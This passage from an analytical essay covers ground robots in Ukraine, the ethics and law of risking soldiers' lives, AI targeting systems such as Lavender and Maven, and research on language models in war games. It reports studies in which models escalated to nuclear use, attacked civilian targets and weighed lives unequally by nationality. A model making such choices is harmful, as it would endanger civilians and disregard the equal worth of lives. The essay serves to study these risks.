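| Signing up another soldier | $27,000 | $22,000 |
| Payment to the dead soldier's family | $148,000 | $333,000 |
| Total | $175,000 | $355,000 |
| Six robots | $180,000 | $180,000 |

The $180,000 spent on the rescue would pay for nearly seven Russian recruits or eight Ukrainian ones. The rescue may have saved the army nothing on recruitment, because a man who had worn a tourniquet for 33 days was unlikely to fight again soon, and Ukraine needed a replacement whether he lived or died. The replacement cost, R, therefore can't explain why the battalion kept trying to rescue him.

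The payment to his family could explain it, since six robots cost about half as much, although Ukraine will also have to pay for his treatment and perhaps a disability pension. Avoiding the risk to human rescuers explains it better. If people had made those six failed trips and one had died, Ukraine would have owed about twice the price of the robots. Russia pays slightly less for one death than the six robots cost, so even Russia would save money by sending robots if it expected to lose two rescuers. It would also save money by leaving a wounded man behind if his death cost less than the robots it expected to lose.

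Commanders don't pay death benefits themselves, and the Russian state can delay the payments. It normally pays a family only after officials register the death, which takes 236 days on average, according to the BBC journalist Olga Ivshina, cited in UA.News' *Researchers identify more than 285,000 dead Russian servicemen*. Meduza reports that some Russian regions have cut their own death benefits by up to 95 percent.

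Money is a poor measure of R for Ukraine. Most of its soldiers are conscripts who got no bonus, and it can't recruit more for $22,000 each because too few men are willing to serve. It might be unable to replace a medic for months at any price.

The battalion from the November rescue showed similar persistence in January 2026, when it and the soldier's own brigade brought back another wounded man on the 11th attempt (Levytska, 2026, *Ground robot helps evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldier on 11th attempt*). But armies rarely publicise the rescues they give up on.

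### How much of this is AI?

Operators control most of the robots remotely, often over the Starlink satellite network, which is harder to jam than ordinary radio. Some explosive robots trail a fibre-optic cable instead. Unlike an infantryman, an operator can sit 50 kilometres away and hand over to a colleague at the end of a shift.

This arrangement depends heavily on the connection. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that Starlink blocked the Russian army from using its terminals in February 2026, and that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to jam the network. Robots that drove themselves wouldn't need the link, but even the latest machine vision struggles with the churned-up ground between the armies. Aerial drones don't have to cross that ground, and both sides increasingly let software fly them.

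Ukraine is therefore good evidence of what an army does when it can send a cheap machine instead of a person, but it is weaker evidence about AI. RAND notes that remote control still takes plenty of operators. AI might let one person supervise a hundred robots, and the army would then need far fewer operators.

### Why the two armies chose differently

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers helps explain its use of robots, but so does the price of the robots. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about 2 million men were evading the draft. Livingstone also cites analysts who put the army's shortfall at 300,000. Russia still recruits about 1,000 people a day. Stalin was also short of people in 1942, and he responded by forbidding retreat. Ukraine's commanders had an alternative because they could buy a robot for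 roughly the price of a recruit's bonus.

Russia's behaviour also partly fits the replacement-cost argument, since it has its own robots and its recruits are getting more expensive. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and says the losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armour for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Ukraine's own General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022, so the claim should be treated with some caution. If it is broadly right, Ukraine is raising M, the cost of the machines Russia expects to lose, and Russia is going back to using people.

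Replacement cost doesn't explain why Russia keeps attacking at this rate. Zelensky claims that 54,400 Russians were killed or seriously wounded in October 2026, a month in which Russia probably recruited about 30,000. Even if his figure is 50% too high, Russia would still have lost more soldiers than it recruited. The Kremlin must value the ground, or the hope of wearing Ukraine out, very highly.

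Politics better explains which Russians the Kremlin sends to fight. Putin promised in March 2022 that conscripts would not fight. Some did, but Mediazona has confirmed the deaths of only about 350 conscripts, compared with 286,000 names on its full list. Conscripts come from the whole population, and their parents never accepted the danger in return for money. The Kremlin seems to think P, the penalty for a death, is much higher for conscripts than for prisoners or paid volunteers. The protection has limits, because officers push conscripts into signing contracts, and at least 668 who signed during their compulsory service have died.

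The same bargain may help explain why so many deaths have caused so little visible protest in Russia. Russia's dead come disproportionately from poorer regions and ethnic minorities, according to Outlook India's *The Human Cost Of Putin's Invasion* (2026), and Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, stopped publishing mortality data in 2025. Ukraine can't rely on that bargain, because it drafts its soldiers from the general population, and stories of wasted lives give men more reason to hide from the draft.

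The use of ground robots depends less on industrial supply than one might expect. Ukraine ordered 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025. But supply to the army practically stopped in January, when a tax exemption for electric vehicles that also covered ground robots expired. Parliament didn't approve a new exemption until 28 May. Missions nearly doubled in the meantime, presumably with robots that units already had or had bought in other ways.

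In December 2024, after Ukraine's first attack using only robots and drones, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, emphasised doctrine. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (2024) reports that the institute contrasted Ukraine's use of technology to offset its shortage of soldiers with Russia's willingness to accept "unsustainable casualty rates for marginal territorial gains". Russia has since kept up those attacks for nearly two years, longer than "unsustainable" suggests. Its doctrine also can't be constant, because its tactics have changed repeatedly, from armoured columns to Wagner's assault groups to soldiers walking in pairs. Recruits who were cheap and whose deaths carried little political risk made all of these methods possible.

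### Fewer deaths or a longer war?

Ukraine's defence ministry describes every robot mission as a potentially saved life. People outside the government can't easily check how many lives the robots save, because Ukraine doesn't publish monthly death figures. But soldiers face real risk on these trips, so the 171,000 that robots have made in their place have very likely saved some lives.

Elke Schwarz, who studies military technology at Queen Mary University of London, worries that weapons operated from a distance make leaders more willing to use force and that civilians suffer as a result. She accepts that Ukraine is acting out of necessity. Ukraine didn't start this war, so her worry applies better to a country deciding whether to attack.

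Robots could still make the war last longer. If they cut Ukraine's monthly deaths by a third but let it fight 50% longer, total Ukrainian deaths would stay the same and more Russians would die. Fedorov has said that Ukraine wants to inflict more than 200 Russian casualties for every square kilometre it loses, a level at which he thinks Russia could no longer advance. The figure in the Donetsk region was 156 in February 2026. Ukraine needs to keep its own soldiers alive long enough to reach that level, and Russia can delay that for as long as enough people accept the bonus.

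An earlier end to the war wouldn't necessarily have saved Ukrainian lives. The war might have ended in a Russian occupation, which Ukrainians fear partly because Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in the first weeks of the invasion.

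## What do armies owe soldiers and civilians when machines can take the risk?

Suppose a Ukrainian commander has a robot that can carry water to a trench but sends a soldier instead. Even if the soldier comes back unhurt, the commander may have wronged him, depending on what an army may ask of its soldiers. An army also has duties to civilians, which can conflict with its duties to soldiers because protecting soldiers often endangers the people who live where they fight.

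### What a state may ask of its soldiers

One common answer is that soldiers consent to the danger. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes the view that people who take on the state's duty to protect its citizens also take on the risks of that duty, including death. This argument works fairly well for volunteers who know what they are joining, but even they haven't agreed to every risk. A firefighter agrees to enter burning buildings, but not to go in without breathing equipment so that the city can save money.

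Conscripts never agreed to risk their lives. A letter in The New York Review of Books (2009) objected that death may be an occupational risk for professional soldiers, but Israel's army consists mostly of conscripts. Some Israelis answer that many conscripts volunteer for combat units. Asa Kasher, a philosopher who has advised the Israeli army on ethics, and Amos Yadlin, a former head of its military intelligence, reply in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016) that a conscript who picks the paratroopers over another unit hasn't volunteered, since he couldn't choose to stay at home. A Russian conscript whose officers push him into signing a contract hasn't volunteered either.

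Kasher and Yadlin think a soldier is still a citizen whose life the state must protect. The state must be able to give him a compelling reason for the risk of a mission, and it may risk his life only as far as necessary to protect other lives. It would struggle to justify sending him if a suitable robot were available.

### Smith v Ministry of Defence

In *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered whether human rights law limits the risks a state can impose on its soldiers. Private Phillip Hewett died in Iraq in July 2005 when a roadside bomb exploded beside his Snatch Land Rover. The vehicle's light armour gave no significant protection against roadside bombs, and such a bomb had killed another soldier in a Snatch seven weeks earlier. Hewett's mother argued that the ministry had breached Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which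 protects the right to life and can require a state to take reasonable measures against a real and immediate danger.

All seven judges agreed that the Convention covered British soldiers in Iraq, and they voted four to three to let the claims go to trial, according to Solicitors Journal's *Soldiers' Iraq damages claims can go ahead, Supreme Court rules* (2013). Lord Hope, who wrote the main judgment, thought soldiers should generally get the same protection through training and equipment as police officers and firefighters. But he said Article 2 did not reach high-level decisions bound up with politics, such as how to divide the defence budget, or decisions by people in direct contact with the enemy. For decisions that fall between these two kinds, judges have to look at the facts of each case and still give commanders a lot of freedom.

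The same judgment dealt with a British tank that fired on another in 2003, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt. English law doesn't allow negligence claims over acts in battle, so Allbutt's widow and two injured soldiers blamed the ministry for failing to supply identification equipment and training beforehand. The majority let these claims proceed too, because officials buying equipment have time to think.

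The court didn't find that anyone's rights had been breached, and Hope warned that it was far from clear the Snatch families could show a breach. In 2017, after a settlement, the defence secretary apologised to Hewett's mother for delays in introducing better-protected vehicles that could have saved lives.

By Hope's reasoning, a soldier's family who complained that a ministry had bought too few robots would probably lose, because that is a question about budgets. They would have a better case if a commander who wasn't under fire had left robots in the depot and sent their son out on foot. Ukraine is a party to the Convention, but Russia stopped being one in September 2022, so Russian families can't bring such a claim over anything that has happened since.

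### No limit on a commander's own losses

The laws of war require armies to distinguish between fighters and civilians and to attack only military targets. Janina Dill notes in *The 21st-Century Belligerent's Trilemma* that the International Court of Justice has called this rule of distinction "intransgressible". Attacks on military targets must be proportionate, meaning the harm to civilians can't be excessive relative to the military gain. Armies may not attack soldiers who are wounded, captured or surrendering, and they must care for the wounded of both sides.

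None of these rules limits how many of his own fighters a commander may lose. If he sacrifices 1,000 men for a worthless ridge with no civilians nearby, he doesn't violate proportionality, because there is no civilian harm to weigh against the attack. Kasher and Yadlin imagine two countries that both use only legal weapons, aim only at military targets and treat prisoners properly. One owes its soldiers a justification for risking their lives, while the other uses them as cannon fodder. The rules of war give no reason to prefer either country, which Kasher and Yadlin call absurd.

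In the rule B > R + P, P is the penalty for a death. The laws of war raise P when the dead are civilians. When the dead are a commander's own fit soldiers, any penalty must come from elsewhere, such as human rights law, military discipline or voters.

### Whose lives come first?

In 2005 Kasher and Yadlin proposed an order of priority, which Bohrer and Osiel summarise in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*. Under it, a state should first protect its own civilians and others in territory it effectively controls, then its soldiers, and only then foreign civilians elsewhere. An army must still try to spare those foreign civilians. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin cite the leaflets and more than 150,000 warning phone calls that Israel used in its 2008–09 war in Gaza. But they argue that after such efforts, the state can't justify endangering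 its soldiers for the civilians who remain. They place most of the responsibility for those civilians' deaths on the fighters who hide among them.

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer reject the ranking. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) retells their main example, in which the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah has seized an Israeli kibbutz and the Israeli army has to take it back. Soldiers would clearly have to accept some danger to avoid killing Israeli hostages. In successive versions, the hostages are instead American Jews who support Israel, then Americans who came to protest against it, then Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as shields. None of these changes seems to justify taking less care. Kasher and Yadlin object that Israel effectively controls the kibbutz, but Margalit and Walzer answer that an army in control of a place doesn't need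 to attack it.

They also think warnings aren't enough, because some people are too old or sick to leave, or have nowhere to go. They accept that a state owes its own citizens more in other ways. For example, it can send soldiers on a dangerous mission to rescue them without having to do the same for foreigners. But when its soldiers create the danger, they must take the same care with foreign civilians as with their own.

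Bohrer and Osiel describe a commander who must capture a town that holds enemy fighters and civilians. He can bomb the enemy's positions or send soldiers from house to house. The table adds invented numbers and a third option.

| Method | Soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Robots lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Soldiers clear the houses | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Robots clear the houses | 0 | 15 | 50 |

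If a commander has no robots, Kasher and Yadlin would tell him to warn the town's residents and then bomb, provided the town is foreign, his army doesn't control it and the harm to civilians isn't excessive. Margalit and Walzer would say he must send in soldiers instead if he would do that when the residents were his fellow citizens.

Margalit and Walzer have the better argument about nationality, and the law supports them, since Luban finds nothing in it that ranks civilians by country. But he also finds no legal rule on how much danger soldiers must accept. A soldier's safety can't have absolute weight, because a proportionality rule would then permit anything that made him safer. Asking what risks soldiers would take for their own country's civilians doesn't settle how much they must accept between no risk and certain death, and a government that was careless with its own civilians could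 pass that test by being equally careless with everyone. Kasher and Yadlin ask why a conscript, who may never have wished anyone harm, should count for less than a neighbour who chose not to leave. Margalit and Walzer can reply that the conscript's army is bringing the danger, though he didn't choose that either.

With robots, both sides of the debate should give the same order. Kasher and Yadlin accept that an army must make sacrifices to spare foreign civilians, and insist only that these needn't include putting soldiers in danger. Losing fifty robots is such a sacrifice. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggests another reason. He thinks the most coherent case for putting soldiers first is that each soldier may give some priority to his own life, and an operator 50 kilometres away has much less need to do so.

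A robot might kill fewer civilians than a soldier would. Luban retells Walzer's story of Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, even though Germans might have come out shooting. A robot could give the same warning without risking a soldier's life.

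The disagreement returns if robots are worse than soldiers at recognising civilians, or if there are too few robots. Suppose the commander's 50 robots could instead hold a trench where ten of his soldiers would otherwise die. By Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, he should send the robots to the trench and bomb the town.

### Is it wrong to send a person?

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that an army has a duty to use drones when they can do the job equally well. His principle of unnecessary risk holds that someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to lethal danger if a safer method would work as well. A common objection is that killing from complete safety is dishonourable or unfair. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) answers that this objection would also condemn older long-range weapons that most people accept.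 It quotes Strawser's description of drones as the latest step in a long history of moving fighters away from their enemies.

Strawser's principle applies when other things are equal, but robots cost money. Suppose a $30,000 robot survives ten supply trips on average, so each trip costs $3,000. If one soldier in 50 would die making the trip on foot, the army pays $150,000 for each life it saves. The US transport department considers it worth spending over $13 million on road safety to prevent one death, so by a peacetime standard the army should send the robot. If only one soldier in 10,000 would die, each life saved costs $30 million, and sending a person is easier to defend.

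The principle also applies only when the goal is good. It gives Russia no reason to attack Ukraine with robots instead of soldiers, because Russia shouldn't be attacking at all.

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), Yale law professor Paul Kahn started with the enemy soldier. An ordinary enemy soldier may have done nothing wrong and may not want to be there, so killing him needs a justification. Kahn's is that soldiers on both sides endanger each other, and each may defend himself. If one side faces no danger, that justification disappears, and war has to become more like policing, where officers can't shoot people just because of the uniform they wear.

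Taken strictly, Kahn's argument has the odd implication that a commander could make killing legitimate by putting his own soldiers in pointless danger, which Strawser forbids. Self-defence also includes defending other people. A Ukrainian robot operator may be fairly safe, but the Russians he fires at are attacking his comrades in a trench. Kahn's argument fits better when a whole army is out of the enemy's reach, as NATO's nearly was in the 1999 Kosovo war, or as an army of robots fighting infantry might be.

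But Strawser's principle is no answer to Kahn either, because it applies only to the choice of method once the killing itself is justified. An army that risks only machines still needs a reason to kill a sleeping soldier it could capture, though current law doesn't require one. Blum proposes changing the law so that armies would have to spare soldiers who pose no real threat and, where feasible, capture or disable enemies instead of killing them. When the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested something similar in 2009, some of the experts it had consulted resisted.

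Robots make Blum's proposal more practical because an army can try to capture someone without endangering its own soldiers. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. So an army may have a duty to protect its own soldiers by using machines, and using them may oblige it to show the enemy more restraint.

### Where the danger goes

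An army can also protect its soldiers by moving the danger to someone else. *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004), by the sociologist Martin Shaw, describes this as the Western way of war from the 1990s on. Western governments relied on air power and local allies to keep their own casualties low, and people in the countries where they fought bore more of the risk.

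In Kosovo, NATO lost nobody in combat. Its aircraft flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and Luban notes reports that this made the bombing less precise and killed more civilians. He puts the civilian dead at more than a thousand, while Human Rights Watch counted about 500. Both figures are totals, so they don't show how many civilians would have lived if the pilots had flown lower.

In 2009, NATO forces in Afghanistan began to rely less on close air support and more on soldiers working among the population. Bohrer and Osiel report that more Western soldiers then died, voters at home pressed for withdrawal, and commanders turned back to air power. In roughly the first two months of General David Petraeus's command, from late June 2010, coalition aircraft flew 50 percent more attack missions than in the same period of 2009. Bohrer and Osiel link this to a rise in civilian casualties, but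 the United Nations mission counted 171 civilians killed by air attacks in all of 2010, about half as many as in 2009. Careful rules about when to fire may matter more than the number of missions.

Yagil Levy, an Israeli political sociologist, found that armies also rank their own soldiers. In *Israel's Death Hierarchy* (2012), he argues that Israel at first exposed soldiers from privileged families to the most danger. As the public became less willing to accept deaths, the state moved the risk to soldiers from poorer groups and later, by using heavy firepower, to enemy civilians. Russia's use of prisoners and men from poor regions fits the same pattern, in which the danger goes to people whose deaths bring the leaders the lowest penalty, P.

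Robots could break this pattern because the machine takes the danger instead of another person. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) argues that the main moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that some of them will. But an enemy who can no longer reach soldiers may attack the factories that build the robots, or the towns where their operators live. Civilians would then bear some of the danger that soldiers used to face.

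### Which duties still apply to robots?

Distinction and proportionality apply unchanged when armies use robots, because they are duties of the people who plan and order attacks. A commander still has these duties when software chooses the target. If an autonomous weapon can't distinguish a person raising their hands from one raising a rifle, the commander can't lawfully use it where people may try to surrender.

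The duty to the wounded may become more demanding. The First Geneva Convention requires armies to take "all possible measures" to find and collect them. When the only way to reach a wounded man was to send a rescue team through ground watched by drones, a commander could reasonably decide that rescue wasn't possible. That became harder to claim after the Ukrainian battalion's seventh robot got through, at least for an army with robots to spare.

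People still disagree about how much a robot's safety should count when weighed against harm to civilians. Luban explains that the law treats protecting soldiers as part of an attack's military advantage, so protecting them can help justify harm to civilians. Saving a $30,000 machine can hardly justify a civilian's death by itself, but an army short of robots will say that losing one means sending a soldier next time.

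The deepest disagreement is about autonomous weapons that decide to kill. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued that they might be unacceptable even if they obeyed every rule of war. He thought that a machine can't understand what it means to take a life, and that people shouldn't die unless a human has considered whether to spare them. On this view, letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, however accurate the machine is. The same complaint might apply to an officer who approves names on an AI-generated target list without really considering them.

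The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a machine decides. Someone under artillery fire can't appeal to the gunner's mercy either. A defender of Heyns could answer that the gunner can still refuse to fire, as soldiers in Petrograd eventually did in 1917. The deaths that soldiers might prevent by refusing are a good reason to want people in an army, but they are a separate matter from the dignity of the person who dies.

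The dignity argument is hardest to accept if the machine makes fewer mistakes. Suppose autonomous robots could clear the town in the table and kill 10 civilians instead of 15. A commander who insisted that a person make each decision to kill would be accepting five more civilian deaths. Heyns's supporters can fairly reply that no army has shown that its machines would do better.

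## Do AI systems used in war count lives cheaply?

Most software that helps armies choose targets estimates how likely a person or building is to be a military target. It doesn't put a value on anyone's life. Officers decide how sure they need to be and how many bystanders a strike may kill. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also recommend actions, so researchers have tested how readily these models choose violence and whether their answers treat some lives as worth more than others.

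### How a person gets onto a target list

An army gathers data, such as phone records and drone video. Engineers train software on the data about people the army already believes to be militants, and the software scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those people. Officers choose a threshold, the software lists everyone who scores above it, and somebody approves or rejects each name.

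Even an accurate score can produce a bad list when civilians greatly outnumber militants. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an army is looking for 30,000 militants among a million adults:

| Threshold | Militants on the list | Civilians on the list | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 (50% of them) | 970 (0.1% of them) | 6% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 26% |
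| Low | 29,100 (97%) | 48,500 (5%) | 63% |

At the middle threshold, the software wrongly marks only one civilian in 100 as a militant, but civilians outnumber militants 32 to 1, so they make up more than a quarter of the list. An officer who wants a longer list can switch to the low threshold without changing the software. This adds 2,100 militants and 38,800 civilians.

The officer who approves the names should catch these mistakes, but people tend to rely on machines too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) calls this automation bias and describes two errors it causes, acting on bad advice and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Acting on bad advice is the obvious danger here, especially if the officer sees only the data the software used and so has no independent reason to disagree.

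### Lavender

In April 2024, six months into Israel's war in Gaza, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described a system called Lavender. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the army depended almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war. Lavender reportedly gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Fortune (2024) couldn't verify these claims.

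The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent of them correct. In Common Dreams' account of the claim, the army therefore knew that 10 percent of its human targets weren't militants. The 10 percent is a share of the list, not of Gaza's civilians. In the invented example, software that found 27,000 militants could have that error rate only if it wrongly marked fewer than one civilian in 320. The claimed rate therefore describes fairly accurate software, but on a list of 37,000 it still means 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants.

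Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 18 people about a year, which is ten hours of checking for every person wrongly on the list. One officer defended the short checks by saying junior militants weren't worth the manpower and time.

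Army commanders also decided how many bystanders could die. In a passage the AI Incident Database reproduces, two of the sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked, where it had previously allowed none, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The sources also said the army used unguided bombs on junior targets to save its expensive precision bombs.

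The army denies much of this. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). It also told reporters that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024), and it says analysts must verify each target independently (The Conversation). The two accounts may overlap more than they seem to, since officers can use a database to rank people, and analysts can follow a rule requiring a check however long the check takes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't settle the matter without access to the systems, though RUSI thinks the evidence suggests that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

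If the sources are right, the limits people set on bystander deaths endangered far more civilians than the software's mistakes did. Among 100 junior targets, a 10 percent error rate would wrongly include 10 people, while the limit would have permitted 1,500 to 2,000 bystander deaths. Most strikes can't have come near that limit, because fifteen deaths for each of 37,000 targets would be 555,000, and Gaza's health ministry had counted about 33,000 deaths of all kinds by early April 2024. But the army was prepared to accept deaths up to the limit. Only the penalty, P, protects bystanders, and a standing permission removes most of it until the limit is reached. The law still requires proportionality, and a fixed number can't satisfy that requirement because proportionality depends on what each attack would achieve.

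### Maven and the war with Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven also used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Citing the Washington Post, the article says Maven helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

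The number of strikes is better established than the software's part in them. The Trump administration claimed 11,000 targets by the end of March, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but "supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map. The public knows about Claude's role only through press reports.

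Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has claimed that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war in Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in 2026 one person planned twice as many in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is at least 52 hours of work per target in 2003 and less than two and a half minutes in 2026. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people may have checked the targets later. An article reposted by SoylentNews quotes another official figure, that Maven can make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people divided the reviews at that rate, they would have 72 seconds for each recommendation.

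On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, next to an Iranian naval base. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it. Military Times reported on 24 March that they still had no official explanation.

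Former officials blame people, not AI, for the deadly school strike in Iran. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they said the site would have come from a list that analysts had built up over decades. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

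These accounts don't fully rule out the software as a cause. A planner with two days for a target might look it up online and find the school's website, while one with two minutes probably won't. But the mistake had gone uncorrected through years of unhurried reviews before the war, so a slower campaign might have hit the school too.

### Language models in charge of imaginary countries

Early experiments had language models run a country in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models are long out of date, but some newer ones have used nuclear weapons more often in simulations.

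Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
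|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. It reached that level twice, both times because the game simulated an accident by replacing its choice with a more violent one. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing.

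Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single multiple-choice questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found much less escalation than Payne did. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. The results differ partly because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. A model with a 2 percent chance each turn would use one in about 28 percent of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length in Payne's tournament. Payne's figures are still far higher, so the rest of the difference probably comes from the pressure of playing against a rival.

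The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, the model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The study had no human answers for comparison, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four simulated crises. The models' choices were similar to people's at first but diverged later, and the models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation.

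Violence in these games is only indirect evidence of how models value lives. A model can threaten a nuclear attack to prevent a war, and one playing to win may ignore deaths that don't affect the result. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured civilian harm more directly in 90 simulated conflicts. It assigned estimated civilian deaths to possible attacks and recorded which attacks GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose. The average estimate for the chosen attacks rose from 16.5 deaths in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. All three models attacked civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid.

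### How many Americans for one Japanese?

The best-known attempt to measure what models think lives are worth is Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and worked out a score, or utility, for each outcome that would best explain the choices. For N people from one country, they fitted the curve

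U(N) = a ln N + b

where a measures how much the number of people matters and b measures how the model's answers favour that country. Two groups are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about ten American lives came out equal to one Japanese life.

That ratio is less precise than it sounds. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. If d is 0.23, one life from the favoured country is worth about 1.3 from the other when a is 1, but about ten when a is 0.1. A slight preference can therefore look like a large inequality when a is small, meaning that the model's answers barely depend on how many people are involved.

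The method also makes the model choose one option, so it can't answer that the lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, which deals with bias from the order but not bias from the forced choice. Jensen and colleagues found a similar problem with their own questions. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of them, models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. They also cite earlier studies in which models' answers to opinion surveys changed with the wording and became more random when researchers shuffled the options.

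Even a stable preference in these questions might not carry over to war, where the choice is about whom to kill and the model works with different instructions and data. I wouldn't use the ten-to-one figure to predict what a targeting system would do, but it is a good reason to test any language model that helps choose targets by swapping the names of the countries.

### Could targeting software save lives?

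Software could also have saved the children in Minab. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and Albergotti argues that a simple internet search might have prevented the strike. An automatic check like this can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose an army has 1,000 targets, of which 10 are really schools or clinics, and a check catches 8 of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. Analysts would have about 58 sites to look at again. Each false alarm would take an hour to review, whereas wrongly putting someone on a list of militants can get that person killed.

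Better detection can protect soldiers too, but it doesn't show who is in a vehicle. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. If the vehicle had been carrying fighters, the warning might have saved some of the raiders. Barakat, a survivor of the attack, says in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

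Nobody has published good evidence that targeting software has reduced civilian deaths overall. Shabibi looked at Somalia, where American forces began using Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose afterwards. But Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, notes that the Pentagon had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017 and required less certainty about civilian casualties. The rules, the software or both could have caused the rise. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still secret.

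### The machine, the limits or the volume?

A hypothetical campaign of 1,000 strikes, each aimed at one person, helps separate the dangers. At the start, one target in ten is a civilian, and each strike also kills five bystanders.

| Change | Civilians wrongly targeted | Bystanders killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| The software makes no mistakes | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
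| Half as many strikes | 50 | 2,500 | 2,550 |
| Only one bystander dies per strike | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

With numbers like these, a stricter limit on civilian deaths would save far more civilians than perfect software would. Based on the evidence from Gaza, I think the limits commanders set are the greatest danger, if the officers who described them told the truth.

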